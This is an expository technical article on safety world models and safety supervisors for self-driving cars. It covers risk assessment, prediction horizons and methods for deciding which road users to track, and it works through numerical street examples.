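# Safety world models for autonomous vehicles: describing the situation, predicting how it will develop and assessing its risk

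## What a safety world model is and what job it does in a self-driving car

A safety world model is the part of a self-driving car that keeps a record of the surroundings, predicts how they will change over the next few seconds and estimates how dangerous those changes are. Its only job is to help decide whether the car can follow the plan from its ordinary driving software or has to slow down, stop or pull over. The ordinary software still chooses the route, keeps the car in its lane and steers through everyday traffic.

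On most cars a human driver still makes this decision. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in levels. At levels 1 and 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks, and from level 4 the car has to drive without relying on a human to take over. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, report doubts that level 3 works in practice, because a driver may need more time to understand the situation again than today's perception software can look ahead. When no driver is watching, the car's own systems have to recognise a developing danger in time to act.

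### Two moments on one street

Suppose an automated car is driving down a city street at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. Engineers call the automated vehicle whose safety is at issue the ego vehicle. This one needs 0.5 s to react to a danger, and its maker guarantees a braking deceleration of 6 m/s². It travels 7 m while reacting and another 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 m while braking, so it needs 23.3 m to stop.

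In moment A, the ego vehicle follows another car 16 m ahead at the same speed. If both cars continue as they are, they will not collide, so all the danger comes from what the driver in front may do next.

In moment B that car is gone, and the edge of a parked van is 20 m ahead. The lane is empty and every object the sensors report is standing still. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van at this instant, the ego vehicle cannot stop in time, because it needs 23.3 m.

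Safety engineers have fairly exact terms for what is wrong in these two moments. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) takes most of its terms from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. In that standard, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, such as brakes that fail to respond. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Scraping a bumper at walking pace and hitting a pedestrian at full speed may be equally probable, but hitting the pedestrian is a much greater risk because the harm is more severe.

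The standard's definition of a hazard doesn't fit moment B well, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Törngren and colleagues therefore use the broader idea of a *hazardous event*, which is any state of the vehicle and its surroundings that may lead to harm. They list four sources: random hardware faults, systematic faults such as programming errors, performance limitations such as a camera that misses objects in low sun, and the operational situation itself, as with the van.

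A safety model has to work throughout the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed the vehicle. The model's *horizon* is how many seconds ahead it predicts. The ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to react and 14 / 6 = 2.3 s to brake to a standstill, so a horizon shorter than about 2.8 s would end before the car had stopped.

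### Why the driving software gets a separate checker

The *nominal channel* is the software that perceives, plans and steers in normal driving. Törngren and colleagues add a second channel alongside it, the *safety supervisor*, which monitors the nominal channel and can take over control from it.

It is hard to show that the nominal channel is safe, though relying on it alone would be simpler. Much of it consists of opaque machine-learning components whose failures are hard to predict, and because it controls the whole vehicle, it would probably fall under the strictest requirements of ISO 26262. Aircraft makers protect critical systems partly by installing more than one of each. A second copy of the driving software would keep the car going if one computer failed, but it would add no evidence that the software behaves safely, and a flaw in both copies can make both fail at once. Two differently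 built versions would be less likely to share a flaw, but the car would need a way to decide which one is right when they disagree.

The supervisor avoids this problem because its task is much smaller. It only needs to bring the car into a *minimal risk condition*, such as a standstill by the roadside, and it can do so with deterministic methods that engineers can inspect. Törngren and colleagues see their design as an extension of the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over from a high-performance one when necessary. The "safety filters" used in control engineering are closely related. Hess, Bohn and Hohmann explain that these filters confine a system to provably safe states, even when the normal controller would leave them.

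Some safety devices work without any model of the world. Adler and Feth, writing about factory automation, mention the safety laser scanner, which detects when something enters a zone that engineers have configured in advance. In the street example, a zone long enough to cover the 23.3 m stopping distance would cause a false alarm throughout moment A, because following at 16 m is ordinary city driving. In moment B, the scanner would miss the danger because the lane is empty. Whether each moment is dangerous depends on how things move and what might happen next, so a supervisor needs some representation of both.

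The supervisor also needs its own representation of the situation. If it relied on the nominal channel's list of objects, a pedestrian missing from that list would be missing from both channels. In the design of Törngren and colleagues, the nominal channel sends the supervisor the state of its sensors, the nearby objects with their expected intentions, and its plan for the next moments, but the supervisor still has additional, independent sensors and a simplified world model. It needs these partly because braking to a halt is sometimes dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. The supervisor has to find a manoeuvre that suits the place, so its situation analysis and planning run all the time, even when it is not in control.

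When should it step in? One set of rules concerns the health of the software. If the nominal channel reports an error in itself, or the car's actual path departs from the path it planned, the supervisor takes over. The other set concerns the road, and here the rule takes the form of an inequality. Let *m* stand for the behaviour of the monitored environment up to now and Δ*t* for a reasonable time to react. A driving scenario counts as acceptable as long as

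R̂(*m*, Δ*t*) < R_max

where R̂ is the estimated risk within the coming Δ*t* seconds and R_max is a threshold that engineers set. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the nominal channel should perform a safety manoeuvre itself, and the supervisor takes over only if that does not happen or if an error turns up along the way. The inequality looks innocent, but everything difficult is inside R̂, and producing R̂ is what a safety world model is for.

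Törngren and colleagues present a design and a problem statement, with no built system or experiment. They report as a key lesson that it is difficult to write constraints that cover all relevant hazardous events. They also leave open whether a supervisor can make up for the nominal channel's weak perception. Simpler and more defensive sensing may catch an object that the main system missed, but it may also report objects that do not exist, and braking hard for them endangers drivers behind the car.

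### Describe, predict, rate

Developers use run-time risk estimates to constrain the trajectory planner, to check a trajectory the planner has already produced, or to monitor the level of danger without reference to any particular trajectory. Schneider and colleagues observe that all of these methods require choosing which features of the present situation to observe, projecting those features into the future under some assumptions, and rating the risk of the projected situation.

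The parts of a safety world model follow from those steps. The *situation description* records which entities are present, their attributes and how certain this information is. An entity may be a road user, an object or a hidden area. The *situation prediction* extends the description to the horizon, giving either the likely futures or all the futures that the stated assumptions allow. The *situation risk assessment* rates those futures by the probability and severity of harm. In moment A, the description contains a car 16 m ahead at 14 m/s, the prediction has to include the chance that it brakes, and the assessment depends on how hard it might brake and what harm a collision would cause. In moment B, the description must include the unseen space behind the van as well as the detected objects. Otherwise, the prediction cannot include a pedestrian emerging from that space, and the assessment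 will rate the road as empty.

Most of the literature measures harm by collisions. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) considers it natural to treat collisions as the main source of risk, and therefore holds, like nearly all work in the field, that assessing risk requires predicting how the situation will evolve. It also describes an alternative, which estimates how likely vehicles are to deviate from the behaviour normally expected on a given road.

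Much of the work on run-time risk comes from Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern. In 2017 its researchers proposed a framework for building safety supervisors from exchangeable parts, so that others could compare competing solutions. They illustrated it with a supervisor based on ISO 22839, a standard for systems that soften or prevent collisions with the vehicle in front. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (Feth, Akram and colleagues, 2018) uses a small, concrete world model, a map of the surroundings divided into cells. The software marks the cells that the ego vehicle and its neighbours occupy now, and then the cells they would occupy over the next three seconds if each kept the same speed and rate of turn. It rates the risk by the time headway, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead divided by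 the ego vehicle's speed, and takes the reciprocal so that a higher number means more danger.

In moment A the headway is 16 / 14 = 1.14 s. Feth and colleagues use 1.5 s as the boundary between critical and uncritical when judging their results, so moment A would count as critical. In moment B the pedestrian occupies no cell on the map, so any resulting value can at most apply to the van. The measure also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary, which overstates the danger in ordinary traffic. Feth and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a simple measure for a proof of concept.

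Feth and colleagues wanted to do without the map at run time. They used the map-based calculation to label scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and trained a neural network on about 106,000 of them to estimate the risk value directly from a camera image and a depth map. In one scene the network gave 0.38 where the map-based calculation gave 0.36. In another it gave 0.39 where the calculation gave 0.75. Nobody can tell from a single number whether the network missed a vehicle, misjudged its distance or went wrong in some other way. A model with separate parts leaves a record that engineers can check after such an error, which is a good reason to keep the parts separate even if each one uses a neural network. Feth and colleagues intended their network mainly as an additional channel beside radar and lidar (laser ranging).

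A safety world model differs from what current AI research calls a "world model", which is a neural network trained to predict how an environment will develop, often in response to an agent's own actions. These learned models are built mainly for prediction and planning. Such a network can supply the prediction step of a safety world model, but it is not a complete one. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the operating assumptions, the bounds on uncertainty and the limits of acceptable behaviour often remain outside the network.

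### Why anyone wants to estimate risk on the road

Engineers have traditionally assessed risk before a product is sold. According to Reich et al. (2020), ISO 26262 assumes that they can produce all the evidence for safety at design time. Feth's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (2020), gives the basic reason this doesn't work for self-driving cars. They have to behave adequately in situations that nobody anticipated, so nobody can analyse their full range of behaviour in advance.

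A car can still be safe without foreseeing everything if it assumes the worst everywhere, but it then has to drive slowly. In moment B, to be certain of stopping before the van's edge, the ego vehicle must keep its speed *v* low enough that 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 stays within the remaining distance. That allows 12.8 m/s at 20 m, 8.4 m/s at 10 m and 5.3 m/s, about 19 km/h, at 5 m. Slowing for one van matters little, but on a street lined with parked vehicles, a car under this rule would travel at the speed of a bicycle the whole way, at midnight as well as when school lets out.

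This complaint is behind most of the work on *dynamic risk assessment*, in which the system itself assesses risk during operation. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. They want "to consider the actual case instead of the worst case", as quoted in Fraunhofer's *Dynamisches Safety-Management für autonome Systeme*. Schneider and colleagues likewise give better performance as the main goal. Their example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with safe distances whose parameters engineers fix during development. They suggest adjusting these parameters to the current situation, because human drivers break the rules quite often and a car that keeps to them can drive too cautiously.

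They call the arrangement that would do this *dynamic risk management*. It is a loop with the safety world model in the middle. Sensors and internal monitors gather information. *Capability assessment* then works out what the vehicle can currently guarantee, and *risk assessment* works out how dangerous the situation is. *Risk control* uses both results to plan how to operate, for instance by setting a maximum speed or a minimum distance, and the loop starts again.

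The worked example contains both kinds of input. The 16 m and the 20 m describe the street. The reaction time and the guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² describe the car, and they can change while the street stays the same. If the car could guarantee only 4 m/s² on a wet road, its stopping distance would grow from 23.3 m to 31.5 m, and moment B would be much worse with the van in the same place.

For capability assessment, Schneider and colleagues already have a fairly mature tool called conditional safety certificates. During development, engineers write down which guarantees a system can give under which conditions, and independent experts check the reasoning. The system then evaluates the conditions during operation with yes-or-no logic. In their farming example, a baler controls the speed of the tractor pulling it, but its developers cannot know in advance which maker's tractor that will be.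 The baler therefore reads the tractor's guarantees on the spot, and these can determine the maximum speed. Risk assessment has no comparably simple tool, and its conditions include what other road users are about to do.

A fixed worst-case margin protects people even if the car's model of the situation is wrong, whereas a margin that the software has shortened because it rates the moment as harmless protects them only if the rating is right. Schneider and colleagues accept that parts of their loop may not reach the integrity that safety standards require, and they call it an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based models can ever be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore use the elaborate risk models to adjust the driving and place beneath them a simple, conventionally engineered last line of defence, which carries the responsibility and should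 hardly ever have to act.

The value of that last layer depends on the rule it enforces. If it always assumes the worst case, the car must again crawl past parked vans, and the performance gain is lost. If it brakes only for people and objects that the sensors have detected, the car can pass a van at 14 m/s whenever the risk model gives no reason to slow down. If a pedestrian then steps out 20 m ahead, the last layer will immediately brake as hard as it can, but the car will still be moving at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h) when it reaches them.

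## Working back from the harm to what must be tracked

An automated car's sensors pick up far more of a street than a safety world model can use, including shop windows, lamp posts, a dog on a balcony and every parked car. Engineers can decide what goes into the model by starting from the sensor data and keeping whatever looks important, or by starting from the harm they want to prevent and working out what information the car would need to prevent it.

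In much existing practice, the dataset determines which objects count, often without anyone having deliberately decided that it should. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) examines the public datasets that developers use to train and test their software. KITTI counts only objects above a certain height in the camera image, nuScenes sets a distance limit for each class of object, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset limits testing to at most eight objects. Objects outside these limits are treated as irrelevant by default, even if they could hit the car.

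Mori and colleagues work in the opposite direction, because driving rules are much better specified than perception requirements. German traffic law requires a driver to be able to stop behind the vehicle in front if it suddenly brakes, but has no comparable rule about which objects a camera must detect. A car can only obey the braking rule if it has perceived the vehicle in front, so the rule implies a perception requirement.

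Engineers take four steps to work out what a safety world model must track. They name the harm, choose a measure of the risk of that harm, determine what the situation prediction must include for them to calculate that measure, and then determine what the situation description must include for them to make that prediction.

The choice of harms determines which vehicles the model must track. If the only harm in moment A is that the ego vehicle hits somebody, the model can ignore the traffic behind it. Suppose, though, that a car follows 10 m behind at the same 14 m/s, and its driver needs 1 s to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the following car needs a gap of 14 m to avoid a collision, so it will hit the ego vehicle. If rear-end collisions are on the list of harms, the model must therefore include the following car. Mori and colleagues include it for a legal reason. German law forbids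 drivers to impede others unnecessarily, so the ego vehicle must detect whether anyone is behind it.

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, make the same derivation part of ordinary safety engineering. Engineers go through the situations the car can meet in its operational design domain and derive which kinds of facts it must perceive and how uncertain it can be about them if the crash risk is to stay reasonable. For pedestrians, these facts may include pose, extent, motion and activity. The specification should also cover what makes pedestrians hard to see, such as poor light, partial occlusion and variations in clothing, and give a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay for each scenario. "The model tracks pedestrians" is therefore too vague to be a requirement. For moment B, engineers would have to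 write something like "the model detects any visible pedestrian within 5 m of the lane, up to at least 23.3 m ahead, early enough to leave time for the rest of the 0.5 s reaction".

### How the risk measure fixes the attributes

The choice of measure determines most of what the model has to record. The table orders the measures from those that need the least information to those that need the most.

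| Risk measure | What the prediction must supply | What the description must record |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Nothing | Gap, ego speed |
| Time to collision | Both road users continue at their present speed | Gap, closing speed |
| Safe-distance rule | The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the ego vehicle responds after its reaction time | Gap, both speeds, both braking limits, ego reaction time |
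| Injury severity | Whether and where they meet, and the impact speed | All of the above, plus the type of road user |
| Probability times severity | Several possible futures, each with a probability | All of the above, plus whatever makes one future more likely than another, such as brake lights or a pedestrian's heading |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In moment A the closing speed is zero, so the measure has no finite value and gives no warning. If the driver in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle keeps its speed for one second, the gap shrinks to 13 m, the closing speed rises to 6 m/s and the time to collision falls to 2.2 s. The measure needs only two attributes because it assumes that neither vehicle will change speed, but moment A is dangerous only because one of them might.

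Safe-distance rules, the best known of which is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, drop that assumption but require more attributes. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the limit that Mori and colleagues take for the available friction, it stops within 9.8 m. The ego vehicle needs 23.3 m to stop, so with a gap of 16 m it stops 2.5 m short of the other car. This result depends on a braking limit that no sensor measures directly, so engineers have to assume one value for all vehicles or have the model infer it from the type of vehicle.

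Neither measure distinguishes a pedestrian from an empty cardboard box. The ego vehicle would hit either one at 6.3 m/s if it appeared 20 m ahead. A model has to record the type of road user if it rates injury, but not if it rates only distance.

In *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, Patel trained models to predict severity and controllability (how well somebody could still avert the harm) for a car that follows a motorway lane with adaptive cruise control. Patel compared time-based features, distance-based features and a comprehensive set, and concluded that a thorough assessment has to combine time, distance and impact. The tests covered one driving function in simulation, so they are weak evidence about city streets. Still, the conclusion agrees with the table, where each measure misses something that another one records.

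### How far ahead to look

The ego vehicle needs 2.8 s and 23.3 m to stop, so the horizon must be at least that long. Arguably, it need not be much longer. If the model confirms in every cycle that the car could brake to a standstill without hitting anything, the car may drive on for one more cycle, because it can still carry out the stop just confirmed if the next check fails. Later checks can deal with whatever may happen in six seconds' time. This argument requires a margin of only one cycle, which at ten cycles a second increases the horizon to 2.9 s and the distance to 24.7 m.

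*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot's sensors, whose range must cover the furthest distance the robot can travel within the horizon. Every obstacle that could interfere with an emergency manoeuvre is then in view when the manoeuvre starts, and the robot cannot reach any obstacle that appears later. On a road, other vehicles move too. An oncoming car at 14 m/s covers another 39.7 m while the ego vehicle stops, so the sensors have to detect it at 63 m.

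The minimum horizon changes with the road and the speed. With a guaranteed deceleration of only 4 m/s² on a wet street, the ego vehicle needs 4 s to stop. The three seconds that Feth and colleagues used for their cell map would be enough on the dry street but not on the wet one. At 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, on a dry road, the vehicle needs 5.2 s and 79 m. Engineers can fix the horizon for the worst braking in the operational design domain, or the model can adjust it using the current braking guarantee from the capability assessment. The horizon must also include the time that the supervisor needs to detect a fault and take over. The thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* estimates such a "forecast horizon", meant to ensure that emergency actions come in time once a monitor has found a failure.

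A longer horizon makes gentler driving possible. Stopping from 15 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 56 m, so a car that looks only 2.8 s ahead detects most dangers too late for anything but hard braking. Pulling over also takes longer than braking in the lane.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe how short horizons can also miss the danger in a series of decisions that are each acceptable but together lead to an unsafe outcome. A slightly assertive merge may cause no collision but still set off a chain of braking further back, and a car that keeps waiting may avoid every conflict until other drivers lose patience and become less predictable. Ma and colleagues doubt that a longer horizon alone would fix this. The system would also have to keep track, across observations, of what it did, how others responded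 and which of its assumptions proved wrong.

More things can happen within a longer horizon. A cyclist who can ride at 8 m/s can cover 22.7 m in 2.8 s and 40 m in 5 s. The area the cyclist might reach grows with the square of the time, so it is about three times as large at 5 s, and a car with that horizon has to consider roughly three times as many cyclists on an evenly busy street. Predictions also become less reliable with time, and a model that allows for everything people might do in 5 s will find a possible collision nearly everywhere.

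Ma and colleagues therefore suggest varying the effort put into prediction. In a familiar situation with plenty of room to recover, a short and simple prediction may be enough, whereas severe occlusion or a shrinking escape route should trigger longer or more detailed ones. They cite RISE, a method that estimates how much predicting further would improve the plan and adjusts the prediction depth accordingly. For a safety supervisor, this seems reasonable only if the prediction horizon never falls below the stopping time. If the model wrongly classifies a situation as easy and cuts the horizon below that minimum, the argument that the car can always still stop no longer holds.

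### Hazard analysis that includes the other road users

Four ways of choosing which entities to track recur in the literature, and the most traditional is to have experts list them. In the *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA) that ISO 26262 prescribes, engineers combine possible malfunctions with driving situations and rate the resulting hazardous events. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop the function concerned. *M.Sc. Nikita Bhardwaj Haupt*, a research project description on the RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau website, criticises this process for considering only extreme situations, which leads to very high integrity requirements and a static picture of the surroundings. The resulting safety measure is often to switch the function off and hand control back to the driver, which is impossible in a driverless car.

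Haupt (2025), in *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, extends the analysis in a framework called STATUS. Engineers first carry out an "elaborated HARA" (elHARA), in which they include the moving entities around the vehicle when they analyse each hazardous event. They then write the results as an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can reason with, and add safety rules. During the drive, the system monitors its own state and the situation and uses the rules to infer the risk. On the city street, the engineers might list a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle as a separate entity, with a rule that raises the risk when the parked vehicle is tall and the ego vehicle is fast.

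This approach gives every entity in the model a written reason for being there, which an independent assessor can check. It can also identify attributes that cannot be derived from geometry. *ReSonAte* (2021), another framework for estimating risk during operation, includes the weather, possible faults and available run-time monitors in its design-time analysis. The monitors matter because a risk factor that the system cannot observe is useless in a rule.

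Haupt demonstrated STATUS on one function, a motorway pilot, in simulated scenarios. This shows that the steps fit together, but not how complete the resulting list would be on a city street. STATUS relies on hazard analysis, and *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* notes problems with the validity and reliability of hazard analysis in several industries, including the automotive industry under ISO 26262. If the analysis is unreliable, two competent teams can reach different ratings, which in STATUS would lead to different rules. The list also cannot contain hazards that nobody thought of.

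### Keeping whatever can get there in time

A second way to choose which entities to track needs no list of situations. The model keeps any entity that could reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle stops, because a stationary vehicle cannot run into anybody.

In moment B the time to stop is 2.83 s. A pedestrian on the pavement, 5 m from the lane, could run 8.5 m in that time at 3 m/s, so they stay in the model even if they are looking at their phone and show no sign of moving. A cyclist approaches on a side street, 40 m from the conflict point, where their path would cross the ego vehicle's lane. At up to 8 m/s the cyclist can cover only 22.7 m in the time to stop, so the model can drop them until the next cycle. They can ride at most 0.8 m in a cycle of 0.1 s, and would need about two seconds at full speed to come within 22.7 m of the conflict point.

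The model should still keep the cyclist's position and type on a list and skip only the prediction and the risk assessment. If it deletes the cyclist, it has to build up the track history again just when that history starts to matter, which takes more work than keeping the list entry.

The test is reliable only if it assumes the right maximum speed for each type of road user. Suppose somebody on an electric scooter is 12 m from the lane and the camera takes them for a pedestrian. At a pedestrian's maximum of 3 m/s they would cover 8.5 m and the model would drop them, but at a scooter's 6 m/s they would cover 17 m, enough to reach the lane. If the type is uncertain, the model has to use the speed of the fastest type that is still plausible.

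The hidden area behind the van is also an entity and must be tested in the same way. The area itself doesn't move, so the test uses the speed of people who may be in it. Any hidden point within 8.5 m of the lane is close enough to count, and someone half a metre from the lane could enter it in a sixth of a second.

The model must decide how many people to assume are hidden behind the van. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives a workable rule for vehicles. It divides hidden space into zones for "phantom" vehicles and "phantom" pedestrians, and assumes one relevant phantom vehicle for each connected hidden stretch of lane. The number of phantom vehicles then depends on the number of stretches, not on their length.

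Some hidden space poses less risk than the rest. *Lane level context and hidden space characterization for autonomous driving* (2021) discards detected objects outside an area of interest but explicitly describes the hidden space within that area. If the sensors can see a moving vehicle but not the road just in front of it, that patch of road is probably free, because the driver should be keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. A model could store "hidden, but probably free" as an attribute of the patch.

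Mori and colleagues turn the idea of reach into equations for motorways. They define an object as relevant if it can change the set of viable trajectories. They pair the ego vehicle with each other vehicle in turn and assume that the other driver does the worst thing friction allows. They assume the ego vehicle also does the worst thing during its reaction time, because its behaviour in that period is unspecified, and then brakes as guaranteed. If a collision is still impossible, the other vehicle is irrelevant.

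At moment A, this means the ego vehicle accelerates at 10 m/s² for 0.5 s, reaches 19 m/s and needs 38.3 m in total to stop. The car in front stops within 9.8 m, so any car ahead at the same speed is relevant if the gap is less than about 28.5 m. This includes the car at 16 m. The test of relevance must be more cautious than the test of danger that follows it. The plain safe-distance calculation requires only 13.5 m. If engineers used it to decide relevance, the model would drop the car in front because the gap is currently safe, and could not detect when the gap became unsafe.

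With this much caution, the model soon has to track many objects. On an ordinary two-way street, every oncoming car within 63 m could physically swerve into the ego vehicle's lane before the ego vehicle has stopped. Mori and colleagues assume that reliable lane information is unavailable, so they cannot use road markings to rule this out. They checked their criteria on drone recordings of German motorways, where the results looked plausible, and left proper validation to later work.

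Engineers can sometimes prove that dropping a distant object does no harm. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a network to estimate how safe a robot's state is among obstacles. They cap the safety margin, so clearance beyond a certain amount does not increase it. It follows mathematically that an obstacle beyond a known distance cannot affect the estimate, so the network only needs to process a window around the robot. This is stronger than a rule of thumb about distance, but it holds only for their definition of safety and has to be derived again for any other.

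### Zones that take the interaction into account

Another approach is to draw a zone around the ego vehicle and require the vehicle to detect everything inside it. The simplest zones have a fixed shape. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) uses a frontal zone that covers 10° to either side of the direction of travel up to a set distance, and two more zones that cover the left and right. These zones are easy to compute and may suit the dense traffic the framework is intended for. In moment B, a pedestrian 5 m from the lane and 20 m ahead would be at about 19°, outside the frontal zone, however fast the ego vehicle or the pedestrian was moving.

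*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) derives the shape of the zone from how the vehicles move and respond to each other. It uses *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory that finds the states from which a vehicle can still avoid a collision whatever the other road user does. An obstacle is critical if, from its present position and speed, it could force a collision however well the ego vehicle responds. The reach test above assumes that the ego vehicle stops in its lane, whereas this method includes the ego vehicle's choice of response in the calculation.

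Topan and colleagues designed the zones to evaluate detection software. The usual scores for such software penalize a missed car 80 m behind the vehicle as much as a missed child in front of it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly uses zones from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and lowers the score for undetected objects inside them. A good score does not guarantee a safe car, because it covers only perception. But a zone that is good enough for deciding which misses count in a test may also be suitable for deciding what a safety world model tracks.

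Zones of this kind tend to be larger than necessary because they have to be complete, so the perception software must attend to more objects than it should, according to *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a follow-up by the same group. That paper splits the zone by manoeuvre. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Lyssenko and colleagues instead assume that the automated vehicle stays in its lane and use a map to limit where it can go. Both methods remove objects by adding an assumption, and the model then has to check whether the assumption still holds. For example, the zone for driving straight on no longer applies if the ego vehicle swerves around a delivery van.

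### What experts know about causes

Geometry shows what could happen but not what makes it likely. Schneider and colleagues point out that the risk metrics in Feth's work had to fit every situation and therefore ignored road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the interaction between road users. Fraunhofer's later framework SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) includes these factors through *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects, with a probability attached to each combination. Experts can draw such a network from their own knowledge, and developers can fit parts of it to data.

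This method is better at choosing attributes than at choosing entities. An expert who thinks about why a pedestrian would step out from behind the van might write down a bus stop across the road, a school at closing time, or rain that makes people hurry. Each of these is then added to the description. However, nobody knows when the diagram is finished. Schneider and colleagues call it an unsolved challenge to identify the relevant risk factors and to combine them into a border between safe and unsafe.

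These methods are hard to substitute for one another. Engineers use hazard analysis and causal models during design to work out which kinds of things and which attributes the software must be able to represent. While the car is driving, reach tests and zones pick out, ten times a second, which of the pedestrians present deserve attention. A reach test can't show engineers that the software needs to represent hidden areas, and a car with only a hazard list would have to treat every pedestrian in town alike.

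### Leaving something out to see whether it matters

All these methods base relevance on what an entity could do to the car. Engineers can also base it on whether the entity affects the car's decision. To test this, they remove the entity from the input, run the planner again and check whether the plan changes.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in a simulator with PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans from a list of objects. In each of more than 80,000 scenes, they removed one object at a time and measured how much the planned speed and path changed. Reordering the list also changes the plan, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. These thresholds are larger than nearly all the changes caused by reordering.

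The researchers tested whether attention could replace this laborious procedure. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how strongly each input feeds into each output, and some developers read them as a ranking of importance. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the method with the best detection rate found that object 98.3% of the time. On straight roads with several lanes and two relevant objects, it found 48.6% of the relevant objects. False alarms were also common. Even with a strict threshold, a single object flagged on a single-lane road was relevant in only 27.9% of cases. In one scene, attention was concentrated on a car straight ahead that was leaving the junction, and the method missed the vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path.

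Removal is the better test, but it only measures relevance to one planner. If PlanT wrongly ignores a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian doesn't change its plan, so the test counts the pedestrian as irrelevant. A safety supervisor must not share the planner's blind spots, so it can't use this test to choose which objects to track. The noise floor is also large for this purpose. An object that changed the ego vehicle's speed from 14 m/s to 12 m/s would not count, even though the change would shorten the stopping distance from 23.3 m to 18 m.

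Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to futures instead of objects, and to the safety decision instead of one planner's behaviour. They call a possible future, or branch, *consequential* if including it changes how the candidate actions rank, which of them are admissible, or how much evidence the car needs before it may act. Everything else must stay fixed, including the task, the candidate actions, the horizon and the safety requirements. In moment B, the most likely future is that nobody appears from behind the van. If the car may hold 14 m/s when the model contains only that future, but must slow down once the model also contains a pedestrian stepping out, then the pedestrian branch is consequential even though it is unlikely.

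The probabilities of all futures must add up to 1, so if engineers delete one future, they must reassign its probability, and the answer can depend on which futures receive it. In an invented example for moment B, the probability is 0.9900 that nobody appears, 0.0092 that somebody appears and waits at the kerb, and 0.0008 that somebody appears and runs into the lane. The car may hold its speed as long as the probability of a collision is below 0.0010, which it currently is.

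If we delete the future in which the person waits, we have to reassign its probability of 0.0092. If we give it to the future in which nobody appears, the probability of a collision remains 0.0008 and the deleted future seems irrelevant. Spreading it over both remaining futures in proportion to their probabilities gives 0.00081, which is still below the limit. But if we give it to the most similar future, in which there is also a person behind the van, the probability of a collision rises to 0.0100. That is ten times the limit, so the deletion changes the decision and the car has to slow down.

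Ma and colleagues say that any such test must specify how it reassigns the probability, but they don't prescribe a rule. A sensible rule would use the probabilities that the smaller model would assign. A model that cannot represent waiting at the kerb would presumably classify everyone it detects there as a runner, which makes the third calculation the right one. A model that cannot represent hidden people would give zero probability to anyone being there, which leads back to the first calculation.

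Removing one entity at a time can also make important entities seem irrelevant. Suppose two pedestrians step out side by side. If either disappears, the car still has to brake for the other, so neither seems to matter. Engineers can avoid this by removing entities one after another without putting them back. Removing the second pedestrian then changes the decision, so at least one stays in the model.

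The test can also only remove futures that the model already contains. If the software does not represent the space behind the van, there is no branch to delete and the test will not reveal the omission. The test saves no computing time during the drive, because it needs the full prediction to identify the unnecessary parts. It is more useful to engineers deciding, before release, what a smaller model can leave out. Ma and colleagues propose the test as a research direction and report no experiment with it.

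### Too much and too little

A model that tracks too much is slow. If each road user may carry on, brake or turn, five of them have 3⁵ = 243 joint futures and ten have 59,049. Mori and colleagues avoid this by checking the automated vehicle against one other vehicle at a time, so ten vehicles take ten checks. They accept that this overestimates what the other driver can do, because it ignores any third vehicle in the way.

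Tracking too many entities also makes the vehicle brake too often. If each tracked entity caused one needless intervention per 1,000 hours, tracking 50 at a time would cause one about every 20 hours, and each time the driver behind might not react fast enough. Engineers also have to verify every additional attribute. By Czarnecki and Salay's standard, they need evidence about range, uncertainty and delay for each one, across all the light and weather conditions in the operational design domain.

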